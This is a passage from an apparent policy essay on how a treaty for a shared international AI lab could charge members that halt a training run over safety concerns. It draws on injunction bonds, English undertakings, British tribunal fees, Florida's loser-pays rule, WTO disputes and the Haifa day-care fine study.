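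The panel will still make mistakes. In the example of 100 halts, suppose it correctly finds the evidence too weak in four of the six obstructive cases, and wrongly finds it too weak in four of the 88 honest cases where nobody proved the danger. Half of the eight members who pay are then honest, which is a poor ratio. But the rule that charged for every unproved danger caught only two more obstructive members, and it made all 88 honest ones pay.

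Good evidence can also go out of date during a halt. If tests clear the run on the fifth day and the member keeps the lab stopped until the fourteenth, the halt may be reasonable for the first five days but not for the last nine. At $3.6 million a day, the charge should then be based on $32.4 million of idle compute, not $50.4 million. A member would risk little by stopping the lab on a serious warning, but would have to keep checking whether new evidence still justified the halt.

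New evidence may also appear after the panel has ruled. Anthropic, for instance, raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its screening software. The treaty should therefore let a member reclaim its payment, with interest, if the danger turns out to have been real.

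## Set the bond and make sure it can be collected

A fair charge achieves little if the halting member loses the review and then refuses to pay. Courts try to prevent this by setting the amount, and often securing it, before an interim order takes effect.

### How an American injunction bond works

*Should Security Be Required As a Pre-Condition to Provisional Injunctive Relief* (Dobbs, 1974) gives the example of someone who asks a court to stop blasting at a quarry before the full hearing. In a US federal court, Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure would allow the judge to grant the request only if the applicant gave security "in an amount that the court considers proper" to cover the quarry's losses from a wrongful order (University of Iowa, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). The judge usually sets the amount after the quarry's lawyers have explained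 what a stoppage would cost. The applicant can then post the bond or withdraw the request.

Applicants usually buy a bond from a surety, typically a large insurer, for a small percentage of the sum each year (Crouch 2026, *The Risk of a Preliminary Answer*). They rarely hand over the sum in cash. The surety files a written promise with the court clerk and often wants collateral if the bond is large.

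If the quarry wins the case, it can claim on the bond by filing a motion instead of starting a new lawsuit. It has to prove its losses, such as idle machinery and lost working time. The surety pays the quarry up to the value of the bond and then recovers the money from the applicant, so the surety loses money only if the applicant cannot pay.

In 2012 Apple asked a federal court to stop Samsung selling the Galaxy Nexus, a phone that probably infringed an Apple patent on search. Samsung estimated that it would lose $95,637,141.60 by the trial, due in March 2014. Apple offered no other figure, so Judge Lucy Koh set the bond at that amount in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She cited an earlier ruling that judges should "err on the high side", because the injured party can't recover more than the bond. The injunction took effect only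 when Apple posted the bond.

At a shared lab, the other members would also have an incentive to overstate their losses, and a small government might not have the data to offer a better estimate. This is another reason to write a tariff into the treaty, so that nobody has to negotiate the sum during an emergency.

### Why the bond is also a ceiling

In the United States, a company harmed by a wrongful injunction normally cannot recover damages unless there is a bond, and then only up to the bond's amount. The main exception is malicious prosecution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Injunctions*. Courts describe the bond as a price the applicant accepts when it obtains the injunction.

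In *Sprint Communications Company L.P. v. CAT Communications International, Inc* (2003), the Third Circuit considered whether a judge could increase a bond after setting it. Sprint complained that customers of CAT, a small phone company, were making long-distance calls on Sprint's network without paying. In May 2000 a judge ordered CAT to block the calls. CAT argued that blocking them would be expensive but offered no evidence, and the judge set the bond at $250,000.

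CAT did not own the phone lines, so it had to ask the companies that owned them to block the calls. In New Jersey, Verizon charged $10.55 to block each customer and $12.41 a month to keep each line blocked. CAT waited almost 18 months before asking for a larger bond. By then, it put the charges at over $2.7 million. In April 2002 a new judge lifted the injunction and raised the bond to $4.95 million.

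The appeals court restored the bond to $250,000. Sprint had accepted the injunction believing it could lose no more than that, and might have decided differently if it had known it could lose more. The court added that if Sprint wanted a new injunction, the judge could set a new bond to cover costs from then on.

English courts ask the applicant to promise to pay any damages the court later orders, with no fixed limit. According to the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013), a court can enforce the promise even if the applicant was not at fault, although it can refuse if the other side behaved badly. The court probably measures the loss much as it would for a breach of contract. In patent cases, Canada, France, Germany and Spain also make the applicant liable for actual losses, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Setting the Amount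 of an Injunction Bond* (2014).

In 2006 Sanofi won an injunction that stopped Apotex from selling generic clopidogrel in the United States. Apotex asked for a $4 billion bond, and the court set it at $400 million. If the injunction had proved wrongful and cost Apotex $1 billion, Apotex could have recovered at most $400 million, whereas under an English undertaking it could have claimed the full $1 billion.

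A shared lab needs a ceiling on what a member can owe for a halt, because a government can't sensibly accept unlimited debt at short notice. But a hurried estimate can be badly wrong, as in *Sprint*, where the bond covered about 5% of the costs that CAT eventually claimed.

### The price of a mistake

In July 2025 a judge in Delaware stopped Hetero, an Indian drug company, from launching a generic version of Nuedexta, a neurological drug sold by Otsuka and its subsidiary Avanir. The dispute was over how to weigh the drug's two ingredients. Weighing them as salts gave a ratio of 1 to 0.5, which the patent covered, but weighing only the active part of each salt gave 1 to 0.56, which it did not.

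The judge required no bond. He called Hetero's possible losses "speculative at best" and worried that a bond of many millions of dollars would discourage companies from going to court. On appeal, the Federal Circuit upheld the injunction by two votes to one in *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited* (2026), but all three judges agreed that the law in Delaware did not allow a judge to waive the bond when stopping a commercial product launch.

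The court sent the question of the amount back to the judge, who could consider that the patent had only about six weeks left. Hetero had already been kept off the market without security for more than eleven months. A bond based only on the last six weeks would leave the earlier period uncovered, so a treaty should set the amount before anyone halts the lab.

The size of the bond depends on what a mistake would cost and how long the order may last. It should not shrink because a mistake seems unlikely. In the running example, a 14-day halt wastes $50.4 million. If the members thought the halt had a 10% chance of failing review and set the bond at 10% of the loss, they would have only about $5 million to cover the full loss if it did fail. The halting member already benefits from the low chance of failure, because it will probably get its money back. The UK Supreme Court similarly thought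 it "misses the point" to drop an undertaking because the applicant has a strong case.

The Federal Circuit also noted that local rules let courts award a party the reasonable cost of buying a bond. Under a treaty, a member could likewise recover the cost of providing security if the review body upholds its halt.

### Governments usually post nothing

Rule 65(c) exempts the United States and its agencies from giving security. If a treaty copied the rule with this exemption, no halting member would have to post a bond, because they would all be governments.

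English law is a little more flexible. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, obtained an order freezing the assets of Sinaloa Gold, a company it accused of promoting share sales illegally. Barclays, where Sinaloa had six accounts, wanted the FSA to promise to cover any losses the order caused innocent third parties.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to require this. It reasoned that a private company sues in its own interest and can fairly be asked to back its claim with its own money, whereas a regulator has a duty to protect the public and only its allotted budget. By default, then, a public authority enforcing the law gives no undertaking, although a judge can require one if circumstances justify it. The FSA still had to pay third parties' reasonable expenses in complying with the order. The court thought an open-ended promise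 to cover losses would inhibit a regulator much more than a promise to cover expenses.

This reasoning only partly fits a shared lab. A member that halts the lab may be protecting the public, but it also owns part of the business it stops, and the British government does normally give an undertaking when it goes to court over its own property or contracts.

Lord Wilberforce raised another objection in an earlier case, where the government had obtained an order holding down the price of tranquillisers. The government's health service bought the drugs, so without an undertaking the government would profit from the order even if it lost the case. A member that used a halt to help its national AI programme would be in the same position.

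International courts have given little guidance. In 1991 Finland asked the International Court of Justice to stop Denmark building a bridge that would block tall oil rigs from leaving the Baltic. Denmark asked that, if the court stopped the work, Finland should promise to cover all of Denmark's losses if Finland later lost the case. The court did not rule on that request in *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991). It saw no need to stop the work, because it expected to decide the case by the end of 1994 and the bridge would not obstruct ships before then.

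In 2017, the European Union's top court ordered Poland to stop most logging in the Białowieża Forest while a case continued, and refused Poland's request that the EU post a bond, Courthouse News reported. A treaty that required a halting member to post security would therefore go further than courts usually do with public authorities. Members could agree to this requirement, but they can't count on existing law to impose it.

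### Collecting from a state

A company that wins damages can ask a court to seize the loser's bank accounts. This rarely works against a foreign government, because state immunity protects most property used for public purposes, including embassy accounts and central bank reserves. Agreeing to let a court or tribunal decide a dispute does not normally mean agreeing to let it seize property. The UN's 2004 convention on state immunity, which few countries have ratified, makes an exception for property that a state has set aside to pay the claim. A deposit made in advance would fit that exception well.

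Collecting from a state is easier when that state is owed money. In 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland over the Turów coal mine near their border, and the EU's top court ordered Poland to suspend mining until it decided the case. Poland refused, arguing that the mine and its power plant produced 7% of the country's electricity. The court then imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day, which Poland also refused to pay, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines* (2024).

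The European Commission deducted €68.5 million from Poland's EU funds. Poland argued that a February 2022 settlement with the Czech Republic had cancelled the debt retroactively, but it lost its final appeal in January 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). The EU deducted about €320 million in another case, over Poland's judicial reforms, according to Euronews (2025).

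The EU collected the money by deducting it from Poland's EU funding, but this did not close the mine. That matters less for a halt charge, because the other members want payment for a halt that is already over. But deductions work only if the lab owes the member money. Poland receives large sums from the EU budget, whereas the lab would have nothing to deduct from if a member only paid in.

The table shows what it would take to secure $49.4 million, the most that a member with a 2% stake would owe the others for the 14-day halt. It assumes that the lab is worth $100 billion, distributes $2 billion a year in profit, and lets each member use its share of 100,000 chips, at $3 per chip-hour.

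| Security | What would cover $49.4 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | The full sum in advance | Some members could not raise it |
| Charge on equity | About 2.5% of the member's stake | The other members could gain votes by rejecting a halt |
| Charge on profits | About 15 months of the member's share | The lab may make no profit for years |
| Deduction from compute | About 11 months of the member's allotment | The member may need the chips for safety research |
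| Suspended votes | Nothing | It puts pressure on the member but raises no money |

Cash is the easiest to collect if a neutral body holds it. If the account were in the United States, a member that halted an American-led project might worry that the US government would freeze its deposit. The deposit should also earn interest for the member, as money deposited with a US federal court does. Dobbs mentions that the state could underwrite bonds for applicants who can't buy them, and a lab could do something similar for its poorer members.

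A charge on equity needs no cash, but under MacAskill's plan equity determines votes, so the other members could gain voting power by rejecting a halt. The treaty could remove that incentive by charging only the future profits from the shares. However, a government might care little about losing money it may never receive, especially if it expected its national programme to overtake the lab.

Paying in computing time replaces what the other members lost, so the value of the debt rises and falls with the price of chips. But if the member uses its allotment to test the lab's models, taking that time away would make the member less likely to notice the next danger.

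Suspending a member's vote is a familiar penalty for unpaid dues. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly once its unpaid dues equal the contributions it owed for the previous two years. The Assembly can let it keep voting if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule.

Suspending a member's vote only once it owes two years of contributions would be too slow for a lab. A member that contributed $200 million a year could leave eight charges of $49.4 million unpaid and still vote. A shorter deadline would help, but losing its vote would matter little to a member with 2% of the votes. Suspending the United States would remove 52% of the votes and could leave the lab unable to make major decisions. Suspending only the member's seat on the review body would be safer, and the member should keep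 its right to halt the lab whether or not it has paid.

The best arrangement is probably for each member to pay a modest cash deposit when it joins and for any further debt to be charged to its share of the profits. The treaty should also specify whether members can cancel a debt by settling another dispute, so that they don't have to litigate the question for years as Poland did.

### Stop first or pay first

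Apple's injunction had no effect until Apple posted its bond, and Dobbs found that some US states have the same rule. Rule 65(c) applies even to emergency orders that a judge makes without hearing the other side. Those orders last at most 14 days unless the judge extends them or the other side agrees to a longer period. On two days' notice, the other side can ask the judge to lift them.

Delaying a halt until the bond is paid would be a serious mistake at a shared lab. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous run has a 5% chance each day of causing $20 billion of harm. Waiting one day for a finance ministry to transfer the bond would then cost $100 million in expected harm. A day's halt would cost the other members only about $3.5 million, and they would still have a claim for that loss even if the member that called the halt had not yet paid the bond.

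However, the history of the English undertaking suggests a reason to want security from the start. According to an 1882 judgment that Dobbs quotes, judges first required an undertaking only for orders made without hearing the other side, when they were most at risk of being misled. A halt also begins before the other side has been heard. But the UK Supreme Court thought that public authorities would be most reluctant to give an undertaking at this stage, because nobody would yet know who might claim or how much.

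A deposit made on joining meets both concerns. The money is at risk as soon as the member halts the lab, but no official has to find it at short notice. If the deposit proves too small, the lab can record the rest as a debt. It should not end the halt over a missed payment, because a dangerous run might then restart only because a parliament was in recess and could not approve the money.

### Let the exposure grow by the day

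A member could risk one fixed sum for the whole halt or a further sum for each day the halt lasts. With a fixed charge of $49.4 million, a government that began to doubt its alarm on the fifth day would save nothing by ending the halt early. At a daily rate of about $3.5 million, it would owe only $17.6 million if it ended the halt that day.

Courts have used shorter periods for a similar reason. Comparative Patent Remedies recounts that in 1910 the Wright brothers' company won an injunction against Louis Paulhan, a French pilot giving flying exhibitions in the United States. The court let him continue if he posted a bond of $25,000 for a month, and later changed this to $6,000 a week, so he could post security only for the weeks when he wanted to fly. But a shared lab should not give the other members Paulhan's option of posting a bond to continue during a halt, because a bond could not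 repair a catastrophe.

*Sprint* suggests a rule for changing the rate. If a halt proves more expensive than the treaty assumed, the other members could ask the review body to raise the rate for future days, but not for past ones. They would have to ask promptly, which CAT did not do, and the halting member could then decide whether to continue the halt at the new rate. There should still be a cap on the total, so that a slow review could not ruin a small country.

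The rate could also start low, since an investigation is most likely to be useful in the first few days. If each of the first four days cost $1 million and each of the next ten cost $4.54 million, the maximum would still be $49.4 million, but a member that ended its halt after five days would owe about $8.5 million.

This schedule's weakness is that it makes short tactical halts cheap. A member that halted the lab for two days every month, perhaps before each round of trade talks, would risk only $24 million a year if the count of days restarted with each halt. If the days added up over the year, the same halts would cost up to $94.8 million, unless the cap applied to the yearly total. The count should include only halts that were not upheld, so that a justified halt would not make a member's later halts cost more.

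## Check whom the charge deters

In the model of the decision to halt, a flat charge deterred a poor member with good evidence but not a rich, obstructive one. Courts and tribunals have long made claims expensive to bring, and studies of who stopped bringing them help show whether real charges have the same effect.

### British employment tribunals

Employment tribunals in Britain decide disputes over matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claims were free until July 29, 2013, when the government introduced fees. A worker then had to pay £390 to take a simple claim to a hearing, and £1,200 for a complex one, such as unfair dismissal. Part of the fee was due with the claim and the rest before the hearing. If the worker won, the tribunal could order the employer to reimburse the fee.

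The government mainly wanted users to pay more of the tribunals' cost, but it also hoped to encourage early settlements and discourage weak claims. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) describes in detail what happened.

Before introducing the fees, officials assumed that each £100 would reduce claims by 1% to 5%. Even at 5%, claims would have fallen by only about 20% for a £390 fee and 60% for a £1,200 fee. They actually fell by 66% to 70% in the long term. The government's own review estimated that an improving economy would have reduced claims by individuals by only about 8%. When the fees ended in July 2017, claims by individuals quickly rose to double the previous year's monthly average, according to Ford (2018) in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*. Ford was a barrister for the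 equality commission that supported UNISON in the case, but these figures come from official statistics.

Low-value claims fell most. In 2012/13, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. By 2015/16, that share had fallen to 8%, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. Tribunal judges also reported especially large falls in claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay.

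The government expected to protect poorer workers through remission, which waived all or part of their fees. It predicted that at least 24% of claimants would pay nothing and another 53% would pay a reduced fee, or 77% in total. The share who actually received remission was very low at first and had reached only about 29% by 2016. That 29% was also a share of far fewer claimants. Of every 100 people who would have claimed before the fees, the government expected to help 77. After claims fell, only 30 to 34 would still have come forward, and 29% of those is nine or ten people.

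The rules for remission were strict. A worker with £3,000 in savings, including a partner's savings, normally had to pay in full. A redundancy payment could therefore disqualify someone who had just lost a job. Officials could also waive fees in exceptional circumstances, but they did so only 31 times in a year when workers brought 86,130 claims.

### Why the success rate matters

The government's review found that the success rate of claims by individuals was consistently lower after the fees began than before. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the rate should have risen. The government accepted in court that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

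One possible reason is that the fees deterred small claims more than large ones. Suppose a worker has a claim worth £500 and must pay £390 to pursue it. A government study found that only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, even after trying to enforce it. For simplicity, assume that a winner has an even chance of receiving the full award and a refund of the fee, and otherwise gets nothing. The claim is then worth bringing only if the worker has at least an 88% chance of winning. With a £10,000 claim and a £1,200 fee, a 22% chance is enough. The fees could therefore deter a worker with a strong claim for a small amount of unpaid wages while barely affecting someone with a doubtful claim for a large sum.

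There are other possible explanations. From 2014, workers had to contact Acas, a public conciliation service, before they could bring most claims. If employers settled the strongest disputes at that stage, the tribunals would have received a weaker selection even if the fees had deterred nobody. The share of disputes taken to Acas that never became tribunal claims rose from 22% in 2012/13 to 80% in 2015/16, but this includes people who gave up. Some employers also reportedly delayed negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee. The published figures cannot separate these effects, so they do not prove that the fees removed better claims than they left. But they also do not support the government's hope that the fees would remove mainly weak claims.

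All seven judges ruled that the fees were unlawful because they effectively prevented access to justice. The judges required only a real risk of this, not proof that a particular person had been unable to pay, and the size of the fall in claims helped to establish that risk. They also recognised that even a fee a worker can afford may make it "futile or irrational" to bring a claim that is worth little.

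A charge can deter even those who could afford it. In 2014/15, about 83,000 people notified Acas of disputes, and the government estimated that about 8,000 of them did not go on to a tribunal because they could not afford the fees. Others said the fee was more than they were prepared to pay, or as much as they were owed. A rich country with a small stake in a shared lab could likewise decide that a halt wasn't worth the charge, since most of the people it protected would live elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court criticised ministers for setting the tribunal fees without considering how enforcing employment rights benefits people other than the claimant.

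A lab could not easily run the check that exposed the problem in Britain, because it might be halted only once every few years, far too rarely to give a meaningful success rate. The members could instead let governments report confidentially when they had considered a halt and decided against it, and whether the charge was a reason.

### Florida's loser-pays rule

The usual evidence that charges can remove weak claims comes from Florida. In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers. For medical injuries between July 1980 and October 1985, Florida required the loser of a malpractice case to pay the winner's legal fees. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that patients who sued under this rule won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements. They concluded that the claims reaching trial or settlement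 must have been stronger.

Gryphon (2011), who favours loser-pays rules, cites a finding that the average trial award almost tripled under such rules, from $25,190 to $69,390. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, quote the same research as finding that the average award to a *winning* patient rose 49%, from $215,828 under the ordinary rule to $321,346 under loser-pays. The smaller figures apparently count every lost trial as an award of zero, so most of the near-tripling came from patients winning more often.

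Helland and Yoon re-examined the experiment with a larger set of Florida insurance records. They confirmed the higher win rate, but two of their other results were the opposite of the original ones.

| Outcome | Hughes and Snyder, ordinary rule | Hughes and Snyder, loser pays | Helland and Yoon, ordinary rule | Helland and Yoon, loser pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 43.5% | 53.9% | 35.6% | 32.9% |
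| Remaining claims settled | 81.1% | 87.6% | 79.4% | 74.2% |
| Trials won by the patient | 11.4% | 21.6% | 17.1% | 25.2% |

The first pair of columns suggests that loser-pays mainly prevents trials that patients would lose. For every 100 claims, patients would win about 1.2 trials under either system, but they would lose about 4.5 under loser-pays, down from 9.5. Helland and Yoon's figures differ, with fewer patients dropping their claims under loser-pays and more of the remaining cases going to court. Their main sample includes only claims filed with a court, which explains some of the difference. But when they added unfiled claims and used a period closer to the original study's, patients still dropped fewer claims under loser-pays (49.6%) than under the ordinary rule (57.7%).

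A rule can also change the average trial award without improving the claims, because it can change which cases settle before trial. Helland and Yoon estimated that about a fifth of loser-pays trials would have settled under the ordinary rule. They did not know which ones, so they calculated the result twice, once without the largest awards and once without the smallest.

In 2011 dollars, the median award was $225,071 under the ordinary rule and between $334,639 and $685,172 under loser-pays, so it rose even under the least favourable assumption. The result for the average award was inconclusive. Average settlements also rose, and the published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, repeats that finding.

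Larger payments are weak evidence of better claims, though. British awards also rose after the fees began, but the success rate fell. In Florida, settlements below $10,000 fell from 49% of the total to less than 37%, which could mean fewer nuisance claims or fewer valid claims for small injuries. The higher win rate at trial, which both studies found, is stronger evidence, but neither study could compare the same claim under both rules.

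### Why Florida and Britain might differ

Florida's loser-pays rule made strong claims more valuable. Suppose a patient is suing for $100,000 and each side will spend $20,000 on lawyers. If the patient has a 70% chance of winning, the claim is worth an average of $50,000 after legal fees when each side pays its own lawyers, and $58,000 when the loser pays for both. With a 30% chance, its value falls from $10,000 to $2,000. When both sides spend the same amount, the rule helps anyone with a better than even chance of winning.

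Helland and Yoon found a jump in lawsuits over 1984 injuries in August and September 1985, just before the rule ended, which suggests that some patients wanted to be covered by it. British workers had no similar reason to welcome the tribunal fees, because at best they got back what they had paid.

The timing also differed, since British workers paid before anyone had heard their case, while Florida patients owed nothing unless they lost. Florida also barred courts from awarding legal fees against anyone "insolvent or poverty-stricken", according to the statute quoted in *Ames v. Lindsey*, a Florida appeals case. That protected poor patients, but doctors complained that they often could not collect after winning. Doctors and insurers had lobbied for the loser-pays rule, but by 1985 they wanted it repealed, partly because one doctor had been ordered to pay a multimillion-dollar legal bill.

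Alaska has long had a partial loser-pays rule, which offers a little more evidence about whom such charges deter. Gryphon reports that the state's judicial council interviewed lawyers and concluded that the rule discouraged weak cases by middle-income people but not by poor people. Someone with nothing to lose can ignore a debt that falls due later, but not a fee due in advance.

A halt bond resembles Florida's rule in costing the member money only if it loses, but it resembles the British fees in requiring money in advance and perhaps returning no more than that to a member that wins. To get Florida's better result, the members should probably keep the advance payment small and pay extra for halts that are upheld. Even so, the evidence comes from people who sought large payments for themselves over past injuries, not from governments trying to prevent harm to others.

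### When an undertaking costs too much

Someone who asks a British court to halt a building project on environmental grounds may have to give an undertaking as to damages, which could leave them owing the developer a large sum. But an EU directive required certain environmental cases to be "not prohibitively expensive". The European Commission sued Britain, arguing that its courts did not reliably meet this requirement.

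In *European Commission v United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2014), the CJEU, the EU's top court, decided that the limit on expense covers the financial risk of an undertaking as well as legal fees. A national judge must therefore include that risk when considering whether the whole case costs too much. Britain argued that judges did not always ask for undertakings and did not demand them from people without money, but the court found this too vague. It ruled that Britain had broken EU law because it had no sufficiently clear rule requiring judges to consider the risk.

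The court said that the directive does not automatically rule out undertakings, and it left the rules on when a judge may require one largely to national law. It set no maximum, did not explain how to value a debt that might never fall due, and did not say that a poor claimant must always be excused.

It did repeat a general test for legal costs, which must not exceed the claimant's means or be objectively unreasonable. Judges cannot assess a claimant's means only by what an average person could afford. Going ahead with a case also does not prove that the cost was acceptable. A shared lab could adopt that last point, because one small member's willingness to risk a bond would reveal little about the members that stayed silent.

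Ireland, which supported Britain, warned that without undertakings judges might refuse to stop projects at all. Similarly, large members negotiating the treaty might refuse to give small states the right to call a halt if they could never recover anything from a state that misused it.

### Poorer countries in trade disputes

Governments have larger budgets than workers or patients, and they can borrow and raise taxes. But they worry about angering other governments. The closest evidence on both costs and retaliation comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), where one member can formally complain that another has broken trade rules. Each side pays its own legal costs, whoever wins. If the losing country refuses to change its policy, the winner may be allowed to impose trade barriers in return, but this threat is weak when the winner has a small economy.

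Bown (2005), in *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement*, studied which exporting countries took part in disputes over policies that affected them between 1995 and 2000. Countries were more likely to join if they had more trade at stake, and less likely if they were poor, had little power to retaliate, or depended on the accused country for aid. The aid result is what one would expect if governments feared punishment outside the WTO, although a study of this kind cannot show what officials were thinking.

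Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, tried to determine whether poor countries' choice of opponents reflects fear of powerful countries or a lack of lawyers and trained officials. If they mainly feared powerful countries, they should file against weaker ones. If they had the staff for only a few cases, they should file against countries with large markets, where winning is worth more. The complaints fitted the second explanation better. This does not rule out fear, because the study compared opponents only in disputes that governments brought, and a frightened government may bring none.

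Both studies concern trade, where a complaint can wait for months and much of the gain goes to the complaining country's own exporters. A government considering a halt would have less time and less to gain for itself, so cost and fear might deter it more. But it might be frightened enough of the model to call a halt anyway.

Even without a penalty for losing, poor countries seem to use a legal right less than their trade would suggest. A bond would add to a small member's existing costs, such as hiring engineers and lawyers to defend its halt. The lab could reduce those costs by paying for independent experts to help any member prepare its case. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, an organisation separate from the WTO, is a partial model. It has given developing countries free or cheap legal help since 2001. Legal help would do little to reduce the fear of losing aid or military protection. That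 fear may also help explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

### When a charge becomes a price

A rich member may instead decide that the charge entitles it to halt the lab whenever it is willing to pay. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes this effect in a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children.

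The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, lateness roughly doubled at the six centres, with no similar increase at the other four. When the six dropped the fine after twelve weeks, their parents kept coming late.

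Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations, but their experiment could not show which was right. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have worried that the centre would do something worse, such as refusing to keep their child, and learned from the fine that it would not.

"A Fine Is a Price" also tested only one small fine, in ten day-care centres in one city. The fine was 10 shekels, less than the price of an hour of babysitting. A large enough fine would presumably have reduced lateness, as Gneezy and Rustichini accepted. Governments may also care less about guilt than parents do, and more about how other governments will respond.

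The second explanation fits governments quite well. Without a charge, a member that halted the lab to win a trade concession could not be sure how the others would react. They might exclude it from later decisions or retaliate in other negotiations. A fixed charge could persuade it that the worst consequence was a bill. In the running example, that bill would be at most $50.4 million, which the US federal government spends in less than four minutes.

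Raising the tariff for everyone would make rich members less willing to pay for a halt, but it would also keep poor members from calling one. The treaty could instead make clear that paying does not excuse abuse. The review body could charge a member for idle compute and separately publish a finding that it had abused its right to halt the lab. A member found to have done so could lose its seat on the review body. A government that had made an honest mistake would face no such finding.

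The members should also be careful about introducing a charge as an experiment, because its effects may outlast it. The parents in Haifa did not go back to being on time as often as before when the fine ended, and a government that had once paid to halt the lab might remember that the others had accepted payment for a halt.

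## Adjust the charge to what members can pay

A charge large enough for the United States to notice could keep New Zealand from ever halting the lab. The simplest remedy is to excuse members that can't afford it. American courts often do the same for parties that can't afford an injunction bond.

### Waivers and nominal bonds

In early 2021 a large oil refinery restarted on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. Within a week it was spraying oil mist over nearby homes and contaminating the cisterns that residents relied on for water. The owner, Limetree Bay Terminals, later supplied free bottled water under a programme that expired in September 2022. Residents asked a court to make the company continue, and the judge ordered it to keep supplying those who could not buy water without giving up other necessities.

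The judge set the bond at $50,000 and admitted this was minimal compared with the cost of the water. In 2024 the Third Circuit upheld the figure in *Boynes v. Limetree Bay Ventures*. The court said a bond would ideally cover the company's whole loss, but a judge can set a lower one so that poverty alone doesn't keep people from getting relief. The judge must first find that the people seeking relief can't post the full amount, and then weigh their ability to pay against the hardship on each side.

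*Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* (2026) defends this approach. A bond is also meant to make plaintiffs "think carefully" before they accept an injunction, and $50,000 was a very large sum to the people of St. Croix. By the time a judge considers the bond, the plaintiffs have shown that they will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Requiring full security would allow that harm to protect the company from a financial loss that is unlikely to be wrongful.

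Some judges require no money, especially when the plaintiffs are challenging the government. In February 2025 Judge Adam Abelson blocked a Trump administration policy and set "a nominal bond of zero dollars", The Dispatch reported. He reasoned that a bond as large as the government seemed to want would effectively keep the plaintiffs out of court. Judges are less sympathetic to companies, such as the drug maker Otsuka in the Nuedexta case.

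The case for waivers is weaker at a shared lab, because no judge would have examined the evidence before the chips stopped. With a full waiver, a poor member that halted the lab to obstruct it would risk only its own share of the idle compute. A small sum that the member would still notice, like the bond in *Boynes*, seems better. The treaty should require this sum to be calculated automatically, without an application, because few British workers received the fee remission they had to apply for.

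### The March 2025 memorandum

By contrast, President Trump signed a memorandum on March 6, 2025, telling federal agencies to ask for security equal to the government's potential costs and damages when someone seeks an injunction against it. The White House's *Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)* covers every case in which an agency can show an expected financial loss, unless extraordinary circumstances justify an exception. According to the memorandum, activist groups bring meritless suits "without any repercussions when they fail", while taxpayers bear the cost and wait for policies they voted for.

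*DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* (Overley, 2025) reports that the Justice Department had asked for large bonds in many cases by the end of the month.

The memorandum could change what government lawyers requested, but judges did not have to agree, because Rule 65(c) still leaves the bond amount to the court. *Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* reports that judges still had wide discretion in 2026 and that appeals courts disagreed about whether a judge may waive the bond entirely. The Nuedexta ruling that year limited waivers, but that case was a dispute between two companies. It is unclear how often judges have granted the government's requests.

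Members of a shared lab that wanted a run to continue would probably make a similar argument. They would ask for full security every time and say, as the White House does, that one objector was delaying what the majority had chosen. A review body that set the sum case by case would face this pressure in the middle of an emergency, which is a good reason to put a formula in the treaty.

### Low caps in English environmental cases

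England caps the legal costs that the losing side must pay the other side when someone challenges a public decision that affects the environment. Under the court rules published by the Ministry of Justice, an individual who loses pays at most £5,000, an organisation £10,000 and a public authority £35,000. The rules implement the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that requires affordable access to justice in environmental cases.

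Claimants must disclose their assets, income and any financial support from others, and a judge can raise or remove a cap if the claimant could still afford the case. In one case brought by the campaign group ClientEarth, the cap rose from £10,000 to £25,000, according to Local Government Lawyer.

A claimant whose legal costs are capped may still have to compensate a developer for months of delay, because English courts normally require an undertaking as to damages from anyone who obtains an interim injunction. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, 2025) require the judge to consider whether the undertaking would make the case "prohibitively expensive" when an environmental claimant needs the injunction to prevent significant damage and preserve the facts of the case.

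To decide this, the judge adds the possible damages to the likely legal costs and court fees, allowing for any cap. The total must not exceed the claimant's resources or be objectively unreasonable, given factors such as the strength of the case and the importance of the environmental stakes. The judge must also arrange a prompt hearing. A shared lab could usefully copy that requirement, because a faster review reduces everyone's losses without charging anyone.

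Low caps on costs in environmental cases give people a reason to present other disputes as environmental. Francis Taylor Building's *Aarhus Costs Protection in Agricultural Subsidy Judicial Reviews* (2026) describes a farm subsidy claimant who sought the £5,000 cap because the subsidy scheme had environmental purposes. A member that wanted a trade concession would have a similar reason to call its halt a safety measure.

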